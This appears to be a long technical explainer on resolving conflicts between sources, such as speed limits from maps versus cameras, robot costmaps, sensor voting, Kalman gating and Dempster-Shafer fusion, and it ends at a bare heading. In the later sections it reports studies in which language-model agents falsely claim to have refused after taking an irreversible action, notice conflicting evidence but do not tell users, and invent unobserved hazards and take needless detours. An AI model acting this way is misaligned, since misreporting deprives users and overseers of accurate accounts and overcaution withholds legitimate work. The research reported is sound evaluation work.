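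Sometimes the lowest value is correct. A lorry on a road with a general limit of 80 and a lorry limit of 60 must obey both, so its limit is 60. HERE offers a map layer that merges general, conditional and lorry limits into one applicable value for a given vehicle and time. Those limits are different quantities, so they don't conflict the way a map's 50 and a camera's 30 for the same car do.

### How Nav2 combines a stored map with live obstacles

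Robotics has a documented version of the rule. Nav2 is open-source navigation software for robots that run ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. It plans routes on a costmap, a floor grid in which each cell holds a number for how bad it would be to drive there. According to Nav2's *Costmap 2D*, the grid has three layers by default: the stored map, obstacles detected by live sensors, and a safety margin around obstacles.

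Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters* lists three ways to combine the obstacle layer with the layers before it. "Overwrite" replaces the existing cost with every valid observation. "Max", the default, keeps the higher of the two costs. The third also keeps the higher cost, but leaves a cell unknown if the map has no information there, to keep the robot out of unmapped areas.

| Cell | Stored map | Live sensors | Overwrite | Maximum | Maximum, unknown cells kept |
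|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new pallet | free | obstacle | obstacle | obstacle | obstacle |
| A shelf that someone removed | obstacle | free | free | obstacle | obstacle |
| A room missing from the map | unknown | free | free | free | unknown |

Under either maximum rule, the sensors can add obstacles to the stored map but never remove them. Overwriting avoids this, but it can also erase walls the robot isn't looking at if the software treats unseen cells as free. The older ROS Wiki describes the maximum as "what you want most of the times". That seems right for a robot that encounters new pallets more often than missing shelves.

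The live layer also stores past readings, and its default settings are similarly cautious. By default, a sensor marks obstacles but does not clear them. When clearing is on, the software sets a cell to free if a laser beam passes through it and hits something behind it. Unless an engineer turns clearing on, as Nav2's example configuration does, someone who walks past can leave a trail of occupied cells. The robot does clear the cells under its own body, but the planner normally steers it around occupied cells.

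With clearing off, the rule takes the maximum over time as well as over sources. Suppose a free cell has a 0.1% chance of being falsely marked as an obstacle at each update. The costmap updates five times a second by default, so a cell in view for 20 seconds gets 100 updates. If the errors are independent, the chance that it then holds a false obstacle is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

Some users do report obstacles that won't clear from the map. In *move_base global costmap is not updated when removing an object/obstacle*, a post about ROS 1, a user removed an obstacle in full view of a robot's four cameras, but it stayed in the planning map even though the cameras were set to clear obstacles as well as mark them. The user later fixed the problem without explaining how, but keeping the higher cost would produce this symptom. In *[ROS2] costmap does not clear when voxels are cleared*, another user's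 robot got stuck in what the user called "ghost obstacles". The maintainer could not reproduce the fault, and nobody established its cause.

### The bias grows with every source

Suppose each of n sources is falsely low with probability e, independently of the others. The lowest value is correct or too high only if none of them is falsely low, which has probability (1 − e)^n. The result is therefore falsely low with probability

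1 − (1 − e)^n

If each source is also falsely high with probability e, the result is falsely high only when all n sources are, which has probability e^n. The table uses e = 2%.

| Sources | Falsely low results per million | Falsely high results per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 39,600 | 400 |
| 3 | 58,808 | 8 |
| 5 | 96,079 | about 0.003 |

With three sources, 5.9% of the results are falsely low, almost three times the rate for one source. The right-hand column supports the rule, since a second source removes 98% of the dangerous errors. Per million results, a third source removes only another 392 dangerous errors and adds over 19,000 falsely low values.

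Both columns assume independence. If two maps from the same supplier both miss a lowered limit, the second gives no protection.

The bias also appears when the readings contain only noise and no outright mistakes. The smaller of two readings equals their average minus half the gap between them. If both readings follow a normal distribution around the true value with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2σ/√π, so the smaller reading is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below the true value. The average shortfall grows to about 0.85σ for the smallest of three readings and about 1.54σ for the smallest of ten.

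Suppose a robot measures an 80 cm doorway with a standard deviation of 5 cm at each doorpost, and keeps whichever reading puts each post furthest into the opening. With two readings of each post, the doorway seems about 74 cm wide on average. With ten, it seems about 65 cm wide, and a 70 cm robot would usually refuse to go through. Averaging the ten readings would have brought the estimate closer to 80 cm.

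### Braking for another road's limit

The lower limit is safer only if slowing down is safe. The earlier example required speeding to be 2.1 times worse than driving too slowly. That may well not be true on a motorway, where driving much too slowly is also dangerous.

Washington's *My Volkswagen Suddenly Slams On The Brakes At 80 MPH* quotes a driver whose car braked hard at 130 km/h, with cruise control on and other vehicles nearby, after detecting a 30 sign on a parallel road. The driver reported that the car also adopted limits for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, for towing and for exit ramps. European rules allow a speed-control system to brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, slowing from 130 to 30 takes about nine seconds and leaves the car 100 km/h slower than the traffic around it.

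Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026) describes similar problems behind a Belgian investigation, including errors involving 30 and 50 signs beside motorways. Drivers have also reported that their cars brake sharply for 70 signs meant for an exit and for small limit signs on the backs of lorries.

None of these accounts shows that the car used a lowest-value rule, because a car that followed its camera would have done the same. But a lowest-value rule does not protect against such readings, even when the car's map has the correct 130. A car with a map-first rule would have ignored the sign.

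In *Scary experience*, the owner of a 2019 Mercedes reported that the car read the limit as 80 mph on a 35 mph exit and 100 mph on a 70 mph motorway, and accelerated both times. It also read a 55 mph limit as 10 and slammed on the brakes. Using the lower of the car's reading and a correct map limit would have prevented the two accelerations but not the sudden braking.

Sudden braking is dangerous whatever triggers it. The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’* describes a Peugeot 208 that stopped without warning on the French A40 motorway and was hit by the car behind, injuring several people. Many reports of this "phantom braking" concern automatic emergency braking, a separate system, so they can't be counted as speed-limit errors. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports that eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint and that the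 Transport Ministry is still investigating possible software or sensor faults. The official reporting form, Démarche numérique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, asks which assistance systems the car had, including adaptive cruise control. The answers may help to separate the causes.

Drivers respond by switching the function off. The Mercedes owner did, and so did a Ford owner in *Phantom Braking* whose car dropped from 75 to 45 mph, apparently because of a partly covered construction sign. An Audi owner in *Speed Limit Detection* keeps automatic adoption of limits off, partly to avoid braking for signs that don't apply. *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* (Doyle, 2026) reports that Thatcham Research warns of the same loss of trust. The same tests found cars displaying limits of 5, 10 and 15 mph, which do not exist in UK law. Under a lowest-value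 rule, any of these would override every correct source in the car.

### One low value is enough

In October 2026, strangers in the German town of Haldensleben replaced a 50 km/h sign with a fake 70. A mobile speed camera, still set for 50, caught nearly 400 drivers in one weekend, and the town cancelled all the fines, according to *Un faux panneau 70 km/h fait flasher plusieurs centaines d'automobilistes* (Pujol, 2026). The lowest-value rule works best in cases like this. Under that rule, a car with 50 in its map would have kept to 50, while a car that put its camera first would have followed the fake sign.

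If the strangers had put up a fake 20 instead, every car that uses the lowest value would have obeyed it. An attacker can lower the limit in a car with five sources by corrupting the weakest one, but must corrupt all five to raise it. Each added source gives the attacker another way to lower the limit. Researchers have made production cars display false 5 km/h limits, which would override a correct map under this rule.

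The same problem can arise by accident. If roadworks end and a motorway limit returns from 60 to 120, a car whose map still holds 60 will keep to 60, even as it passes signs showing 120, until someone updates the map. The outdated limit is like the shelf that stays in the robot's map after its removal.

### When every path looks unsafe

A robot moving among people can be left with nowhere to go if it takes the worst case from every prediction. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) partly attributes it to combining overly cautious predictions of where each person might walk, which together block every movement. As a hypothetical example, if each of ten people leads the planner to rule out 30% of the possible directions, independently of the others, only 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, remain.

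Even with perfect knowledge of each person's path, a robot can freeze in a crowd if its software doesn't account for people making way for it. One workaround is to take an essentially arbitrary path through the crowd, so too much caution in the map can lead to a manoeuvre that is often dangerous.

The robot's performance also suffers well before it stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. It treats a self-driving car creeping across a junction as part of the same problem.

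Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes how a robot in a simulated grid world can become paralyzed when overly conservative collision margins rule out every first step. Howard also shows that learned avoidance can persist and cause long detours even when the robot has a full view of a safe route. Standing still also delays help if the robot is on its way to assist someone.

Language models that plan routes can also be overcautious because they add hazards nobody observed. In *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026), Claude Opus 5 assumed that a dry floor had a film of water too thin to see and took a route twice as long. It agreed best with the paper's reference judgments but detoured around 91% of the regions, compared with 82% for the paper's own method. With a larger thinking budget, the robot in one problem put its own safety ahead of a person's,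 avoiding a puddle rather than the person, who was crouching beside a fallen cane.

### What caution means for an agent

Software can pick the lowest or highest speed limit or cost because these values can be ranked from safer to riskier, but many values an agent handles can't be. If an agent's notes list port 8080 and the configuration file lists 9090, the smaller number is no safer. Caution then has to apply to what the agent does, which could mean not acting, choosing an action that someone can undo, or making a weaker claim.

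*Designing for Doubt*, a 2026 paper, argues that an agent should stop when it finds a conflict, because a chatbot's mistake leaves the outside world unchanged, while an agent's early mistake can limit every later correction. But stopping at every apparent conflict has the same bias as taking the lowest limit. If an agent checks for conflicts at each of 20 steps, with a 2% false alarm rate per check, it abandons 33% of the tasks it could have finished correctly.

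*AgentAbstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark that can measure both kinds of error. Each task comes in two versions, one that the agent should carry out and one with a single added trigger that should make it stop. An agent that always refuses would pass the second version of every task and fail the first. The tests also revealed "post-hoc abstention", in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then claims to have refused, which a tester who read only the final message would count as caution.

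For the second option, *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into an order that could replace "lowest": those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those with permanent effects. Examples would be, in order, reading a file, renaming it, refunding a payment and sending an email. Under a most-cautious rule, an agent with conflicting information would pick the available action nearest the start of that list. According to the paper, a better model cannot make a permanent action easier to undo, but better tools can, for example by adding a way to reverse a booking.

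Even reading can do harm. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), five models played 20,520 episodes in 60 small simulated worlds where reading a record can rule out a later change. The agent should leave some records unread and must read others, and some are worth reading even though doing so rules out a change. A rule of "when in doubt, look first" would fail on the records the agent should leave unread.

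Another difficulty with reversible actions is that someone has to know there is something to reverse. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, a study from November 2026, gave agents requests that could refer to more than one record. When the action could be undone, the agents went ahead more often and disclosed little about the other matching record. In one setting where the action was an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through, when it was too late to undo.

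These tests examine when agents act, look and disclose. None of them has an agent settle a conflict between stored and observed values by taking the most cautious one, so they don't show how well that rule would work.

The third option, claiming less, means asserting only what the sources agree on. An agent that remembers version 2 of a library and finds version 4 in the registry could report that the latest version is at least 2. That is true but almost useless to someone who wants to install the library. Adding sources makes the agent leave out more. If each of ten sources independently omits or contradicts 5% of true statements, an agent that asserts only what all ten support will leave out about 40% of them.

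## Plausibility checks, votes and calls for help

A disagreement between the map and the camera is also evidence that one of them is faulty, so a system can check whether each value is possible, look for a third source, switch to a backup or ask a person.

### Filtering out impossible values

The simplest check needs only one source. Software discards any value that isn't possible on that road. A list of legal limits would have removed the 5, 10 and 15 mph readings in the British test cars. The Volkswagen that braked from 130 km/h for a 30 sign on a parallel road needed a stricter filter that rejects 30 on a motorway.

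Such a filter is nearly always right. Suppose one motorway stretch in 100,000 really has a limit of 30, perhaps because police are slowing traffic past an accident, and the camera falsely reads 30 on one stretch in 1,000. Then only about 1% of readings of 30 are correct. But the car also ignores those correct readings, made where somebody had a strong reason to put up the sign.

The filter also relies on stored knowledge, because the car uses its map and position to work out that it is on a motorway. If the position is a few metres off and the car is on the service road, the filter discards a correct reading of 30. It also can't catch a believable error, such as a reading of 50 in a town where the limit is 30.

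### TNO's comparison of three sources

The design by van de Sluis and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO combines a plausibility filter with a vote among the camera, the map and the road operator's message. Each source has its own detector. The message detector checks the electronic signature, the format and the timing. A valid signature shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but a road operator can sign an outdated speed limit.

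Besides the trust score, which tracks each source's record, the software calculates a quality score that rates only the current value. It recalculates this score whenever a source supplies a new limit. The software can temporarily exclude a source with a poor record, and the car can report suspected errors to whoever supplied the data.

The software chooses a speed limit by a two-out-of-three comparison. If the camera reads 30, the map lists 50 and the message gives 30, two sources agree on 30. The software also applies thresholds and weights that depend on the situation, so one strongly supported value could override two weakly supported ones. The paper doesn't give the thresholds or weights. It also doesn't describe an "unknown" output for when all three values differ, because the speed assistant needs a single limit to act on.

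The trust score could mislead the car in two ways. A map that was accurate on a thousand unchanged roads can still have a high score on a street where the limit has just changed. The software also can't know the true limit while driving, so it has to detect errors partly by comparing the sources. If two of them share an error, the correct third source looks faulty and may lose trust.

The team planned to test the system on motorways around Eindhoven in 2025, showing the driver the chosen limit without controlling the car's speed. Their tools can inject conflicts by adding predefined errors to the road operator's messages, but the paper describes no way to do this for the camera or the map. TNO's *Automated driving* (2026) reports that the institute has since tested technologies from the same project on public roads and closed sites. TNO does not appear to have published how often the speed-limit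 system picks the right value.

### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

The camera maker Mobileye has published a scheme for decisions that a vote can't settle. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by its chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, begins with a case where a vote works. A car with a camera, a radar and a lidar is following another vehicle, and only some of the sensors indicate a need for hard braking. The car brakes if at least two of the three do.

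If each sensor is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the vote is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. At an ε of 2%, that is 1,184 errors per million each for needless braking and missed braking. In the earlier calculation, the most-cautious rule gave 58,808 for needless braking and 8 for missed braking at the same error rate, so the vote misses more dangers but raises far fewer false alarms.

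Voting fails when three systems each predict where the lane runs, because three curves will almost never match exactly. Mobileye's answer is to assign the systems different jobs:

- The Primary proposes a lane.
- The Guardian checks whether the proposal is valid.
- The Fallback proposes a lane of its own, which the car uses if the Guardian rejects the Primary's.

Mobileye points out that for a yes-or-no decision this is the same as a vote. If the camera (Primary) and radar (Guardian) agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the lidar (Fallback) will match one or the other.

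The scheme produces a wrong lane in three cases. The table gives their probabilities when each system fails 1% of the time, independently.

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | accepts it by mistake | right or wrong | 0.0100% |
| right | rejects it by mistake | wrong | 0.0099% |
| wrong | correctly rejects it | wrong | 0.0099% |

The total is 0.0298%, or about one in 3,360, exactly the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. The bottom row shows a limitation of the scheme. The Guardian correctly rejects a wrong lane, but nothing checks the Fallback, so the car switches to another wrong lane.

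BMW uses a related arrangement in its Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road under limited conditions. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car normally follows a channel that fuses all its sensors. Each sensor channel also computes its own safety constraint, and if the car violates two or more of these constraints, it switches to a safe fallback path. Requiring two violations protects against an emergency stop for an object that only one sensor detects.

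### What independence is worth

The slides state that Mobileye's theorem assumes the three systems fail independently. The assumption also determines how much testing a car needs. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. The company argues that combining the two systems cuts the data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

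To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, testers need about 300 million hours without a failure. But if two independent subsystems each fail at most once in 10,000 hours, they fail together at most once in 100 million hours, and testing each of them takes only about 37,000 hours.

This saving is attractive because direct proof is expensive. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that labelling enough images to prove better-than-human safety directly would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's yearly economic output.

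They then trained image-recognition networks to be as different as possible, with separate data, designs and starting points. The networks' errors still had a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 would mean independence. In the example above, a correlation of 0.01 would make the two subsystems fail together about 100 times in 100 million hours instead of once. At 0.6 they would fail together about 6,000 times, compared with 10,000 failures for one subsystem alone. Testing each subsystem separately would not reveal how often they fail together.

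These networks classified handwritten characters and small pictures, so the 0.6 figure is not an estimate for a camera and a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues found that giving the networks different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to deliver the full saving. Mobileye's split by sensor type is therefore a sensible choice. The company claims only that the split "increases the 'independence'", but its safety methodology multiplies the two miss rates as if they were fully independent.

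Some faults affect every sensor at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well when, for example, sunlight blinds the camera but the radar still measures distances. This independence can break down when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can also shift the sensors' positions relative to one another while each still appears healthy.

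### Votes among sources with a common origin

A map that a supplier builds from camera readings can repeat the cameras' errors, so a vote that counts both the map and a camera can also go wrong. If every camera reads a scratched 80 sign as 30, the car's camera and the map outvote the road operator's correct message two to one.

If the map copies all the camera's errors, the road operator's message can never outvote the camera and map. Three independent sources, each wrong 1% of the time, would give a wrong majority about 0.03% of the time, but this car is wrong 1% of the time, the same as with the camera alone. The remedy is to record where each value came from and count the camera and map as one source. That leaves two votes, which are enough to detect a conflict but not to settle it. In TNO's design, the road operator's message is a useful third source because it doesn't come from reading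 the sign. It loses that advantage if the map supplier took its limits from the same operator's database.

Votes among language models have the same problem, since the models learn from overlapping text. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

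*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much such a panel is worth. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges amount to is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

which here gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same ceiling in another form.

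Choosing more accurate models doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Choosing different kinds of models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The largest gain, 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, came on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. There the diverse panels left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right, so much of the benefit came from not agreeing on a wrong answer.

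### Reporting the value as unknown

When three sources give three different speed limits, the most accurate output is "unknown". A display can show this easily, and European rules already require a question mark beside a limit that the car only assumes. A car that controls its own speed also needs a suitable action for when the limit is unknown.

Software may also fail to choose that action. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026), from the carmaker Li Auto's security team, tested models that must pick from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's request. The list included a fallback for cases that fit no other option. The models often classified such a case correctly but still didn't choose the fallback, and some errors remained even when the testers supplied the right category. Rewording the fallback rule without changing its logic changed many decisions. A tester therefore has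 to check separately that the system detects a conflict and that it then takes the fallback.

### The San Francisco power cut

A driverless taxi's last resort is to ask a person elsewhere for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars have a stored rule to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask for confirmation before it proceeds.

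Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service, told cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited.

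The backlog is another case where shared causes break an assumption of independence. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute, and staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, about ten arrive each minute, and more than 20 arrive in fewer than two minutes out of a thousand. Now suppose 300 cars reach a dark signal within the same five minutes and all ask for help. Staff answer 100 requests in that time, and they need another ten minutes to answer the other 200.

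Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, said some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, and the most important request could be last in the queue. That is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its solution was to send all its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible, because a single outage can explain thousands of dark lights. But with fewer checks by people, the cars depend more on the outage information being current.

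### Agents that notice a conflict and don't report it

An agent can also ask for help by telling its user that the evidence conflicts. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, measured how often agents do this, using three scores:

- Identify measures whether the agent noticed a specific conflict or gap before its final answer. It compares cases with a conflict against cases without one, so an agent that sees conflicts everywhere also scores badly.
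- Solve is the share of noticed gaps after which the agent made a new tool call, never repeated an identical call and finished within its step limit. It rewards the attempt, even if the answer is wrong.
- Escalate is the share of wrong answers in conflict cases where the final message reported a specific uncertainty, such as two sources giving different years. A general "I'm not certain" doesn't count.

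The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5, Nemotron-ToolOrchestra with an 8-billion-parameter model, and Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5. In the first test, each agent received a factual question with two passages that contradicted each other. The test used only questions to which the underlying model gave the same answer from memory when asked in two ways. For comparison, the agents also answered with passages that agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such stable answers, so it has no result.

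| Agent | Correct, passages agree | Correct, passages conflict | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 58.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-Agent (9B) | 65.0% | 4.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-Agent (27B) | 60.0% | 6.5% | 49.3% |
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra | 39.0% | 3.0% | 68.0% |

Every agent lost at least 36 points. The size of the loss is suspicious, because an agent that picked one of the two passages at random should score much higher than 3% if one correct value were enough. The study's automatic grader was instructed to accept an answer only if it covered every reference answer, so some of the loss may come from agents that gave one value where both were required.

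The second test used longer tasks from three benchmarks that require searching and reasoning, and focused on conflict cases, where the model was confidently wrong from memory. On MoNaCo, whose questions draw on many documents, OpenHands scored 30.1% on the conflict cases and 50.2% on the others. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, all the agents did slightly or clearly better on the conflict cases. The conflict cases and the others were different questions, so the conflict alone may not explain either difference.

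The gap between noticing a conflict and reporting it is clearest in Claude Code's results on BrowseComp. It scored 90% on Identify and answered 55% of the conflict cases correctly, but it scored zero on Escalate, reporting a specific conflict in none of its roughly 50 wrong answers. Across all agents and benchmarks, the fitted Escalate rate fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high. Users of the more accurate agents therefore get fewer wrong answers but are less likely to be warned about each one.

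When agents ended with a wrong answer, the correct one had most often first appeared in the first tenth of their steps. In those runs, the agents had found the answer, though they may not have recognised a conflict. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may discourage agents from admitting doubt. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to abstain.

On MoNaCo, adding a short instruction to name any conflicts raised Escalate from 1.6 to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9 to 60.8% for Claude Code. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2%, and Claude Code's from 8.3 to 3.7%. On BrowseComp, Claude Code's Escalate reached only 3.9% with the instruction. The study didn't test whether the changes between the two prompts were statistically significant.

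The scores also depend on GPT-5's judgement of what counts as noticing or reporting a conflict. GPT-5 matched the majority of three human annotators on 70% of the Identify samples and 72% of the Escalate samples, while the annotators agreed with one another on 76% and 85%. Two other judge models were stricter than GPT-5, so a harsh judge is unlikely to explain the low reporting rates. Each agent framework ran only with its own models, so the results don't show whether the model or the software around it loses the warning.

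Sun and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit action for abstaining or escalating, so that a conflict noticed early in a task still reaches the user many steps later. How well this would work depends on how often agents raise doubts about correct answers, which Escalate doesn't measure. It is calculated only from wrong answers, so an agent that attached a specific doubt to every answer would score 100%, even though its user would have to check them all.

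## Weighting each source by its reliability

When a system's map and camera disagree, it can combine their values instead of choosing one or calling for help, provided it can estimate how much error to expect from each. It gives more weight to the more precise source. The system can average two measurements of a lane line, since the line can lie between them, but for a speed limit it has to pick one of the candidate values.

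### Averaging by precision

Suppose a car's HD map places a lane line at 0 m, measured sideways from some reference point, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The camera places the same line at 0.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The calculation uses variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. The stored value has a variance P of 0.01 and the sensor has a variance R of 0.04. The sensor's weight is

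P / (P + R) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from the map to the camera, to 0.1 m. If both variances are right and the two errors are independent, no other weighted average has a smaller expected squared error.

This weight is the core of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a vehicle's position. The filter first predicts the new position from motion sensors and raises P, because those sensors drift. It then uses the weight to combine that prediction with a new reading, lowers P to (1 − weight) × P, and repeats both steps. In the example, P falls from 0.01 to 0.008 after the reading.

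If a road crew has repainted the line half a metre to the side, the camera is right and the fused estimate is 40 cm off. The map's standard deviation of 0.1 m reflects how precisely the surveyor measured the old line, but not the chance that somebody would move it. If the map's standard deviation had been 0.5 m, the camera's weight would have been 0.86 and the estimate 0.43 m. A map with too small a standard deviation can therefore override a correct camera almost as easily under fusion as under a map-first rule.

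The filter's estimate also becomes less uncertain after the conflict. Its standard deviation drops from 0.1 m to about 0.09 m, the same drop as if the camera had agreed with the map, because the new variance depends only on the two old variances and not on the size of the disagreement.

### The surprise test

Most filters check a reading before using it. They square the disagreement and divide by the sum of the variances, here 0.5² / 0.05 = 5. If the stated variances are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the result exceeds 3.84 only one time in 20. A filter with a 95% gate therefore treats the camera's reading as an outlier. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes this chi-squared test as one of the most widely used outlier checks for Kalman filters. A filter can discard the outlier or give it less weight.

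If the filter discards the reading, the estimate stays at 0 m. With these variances, the gate rejects every reading more than 44 cm from the map's line, so a reading 30 cm away shifts the estimate by 6 cm, but one 50 cm away doesn't shift it. Allowing for noise, the gate is more likely to reject a first reading the further the crew moved the line: it would reject about 61% of first readings after a move of 50 cm, and over 99% after a move of a metre.

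The gate keeps out bad readings when the map is right, but when the map is stale it also rejects correct readings, which amounts to a "stored knowledge wins" rule inside a system meant to weigh its sources. This can continue indefinitely because a rejected reading changes neither the estimate nor P, so each new frame fails the same test.

Engineers have several remedies:

- They can let the stored value lose precision over time. If P grows by 0.001 between readings, the gate accepts the 17th reading in the example, which moves the estimate to about 0.2 m, and later readings move it further.
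- They can count rejections. A correct filter rejects a good reading one time in 20, so five rejections in a row would happen by chance only once in about three million runs if the errors were independent. The filter can then raise P sharply or start again from the sensor.
- They can use a surprising reading at reduced weight. If the filter raises R until the reading just passes the test, the estimate moves by about 8 cm.
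- They can include the possibility of a change in the calculation. Suppose 0.5% of lines have moved, each to a random position within a metre of the old one. After one reading at 0.5 m, the chance that this line has moved is under 2%. After ten independent readings that average 0.5 m, it is about 85%.

The last remedy comes closest to the problem because it distinguishes a slight survey error from a line that someone has moved. However, it needs an estimate of how often lines move, which is hard to get. All four remedies also make it easier for a faulty camera to override a good map. How well they work depends on how accurate the variances are, which engineers can check against the errors they later observe.

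### Hand-set weights for speed limits

A system can apply Bayes' rule to every legal speed limit at once instead of the two in the earlier calculation. *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, by Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, describes such a method for German roads, developed at Siemens and the car supplier VDO. The camera software scores how well the image fits each type of sign. The system multiplies each score by a probability derived from the map and chooses the limit with the highest product.

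In one example, the camera software scored an 80 sign as 0.50 for 60 and 0.45 for 80. The map listed the road as a motorway with a limit of 80, which gave 80 a map value of 1 and 60 a map value of 0.7. Multiplying the camera scores by the map values gave 0.45 for 80 and 0.35 for 60, so the system chose the right limit.

The map values are hard to find. A full table for all signs, road types and map limits has 2,784 entries, and Bahlmann and colleagues estimated that filling it from data would take hundreds of thousands of labelled road segments, so they wrote rules instead. The map's own limit gets 1, any lower limit that is usual for that type of road gets 0.7, and any limit above the map's gets 0.

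The zero for any limit above the map's is a precedence rule inside a weighted scheme. If a town raises a limit from 50 to 80 and the map still shows 50, the product for 80 is zero however clearly the camera detects the new sign. Bahlmann and colleagues assumed that the true limit is never higher than the map's, because they expected the two to differ only at roadworks, under electronic signs or on unmapped streets. The assumption fails when the map still shows a roadworks limit after the work has ended.

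The 0.7 weight has the opposite effect. A lower limit wins if its camera score is more than about 1.43 times the score for the map's limit. If 0.5% of limits had fallen, as in the earlier example, the odds in the map's favour would be 199 to 1 instead of 10 to 7. With these weights, the camera can easily lower the limit but never raise it, so the scheme behaves much like a rule that the lowest value wins.

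*Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistant* (2014), the patent on the method, warns that badly chosen values bias the result towards one source. The original paper describes its tuning as ad hoc and supports the method with only the example above, without an error rate.

It also points out how a false conflict can arise. The camera sees a speed limit sign before the car reaches the stretch where the limit applies. If the system compares that sign with the map's limit for the car's current position, the two will differ at every change of limit. The system therefore has to wait a few seconds until the car reaches the new stretch, or look up the map entry ahead.

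### Belief masses and the conflict term

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every limit, even from a source that has no information. Dempster-Shafer theory lets part of the belief from a source stay uncommitted. Each source's belief mass, which totals 1, is divided among sets of possible limits. Mass on the set that contains only 30 supports 30, and mass on the set of all limits represents ignorance.

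Suppose the camera assigns a mass of 0.8 to a limit of 30 and 0.2 to "any limit", while the map assigns 0.9 to a limit of 50 and 0.1 to "any limit". Dempster's rule multiplies each of the camera's masses by each of the map's and assigns the product to the limits that both allow.

| Camera's mass | Map's mass | Product | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (0.8) | any limit (0.1) | 0.08 | 30 |
| any limit (0.2) | 50 (0.9) | 0.18 | 50 |
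| any limit (0.2) | any limit (0.1) | 0.02 | any limit |
| 30 (0.8) | 50 (0.9) | 0.72 | nothing, since no limit is both 30 and 50 |

The product in the bottom row is the conflict term, K. The rule drops it and divides the other products by 1 − K, here 0.28, so that they add up to 1 again. This step, called normalisation, leaves 0.64 on 50, 0.29 on 30 and 0.07 on "any limit", so the car shows 50.

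The theory handles an unreliable source by discounting it. A discount rate of α multiplies every mass the source has assigned by (1 − α) and moves the remainder to "any limit". With α at 0.5, the map's 0.9 on 50 becomes 0.45, and its mass on "any limit" rises to 0.55. K falls to 0.36, and the result is 0.69 for 30 and 0.14 for 50. The observations are the same, but the car now shows 30 because of the choice of α.

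### Zadeh's objection

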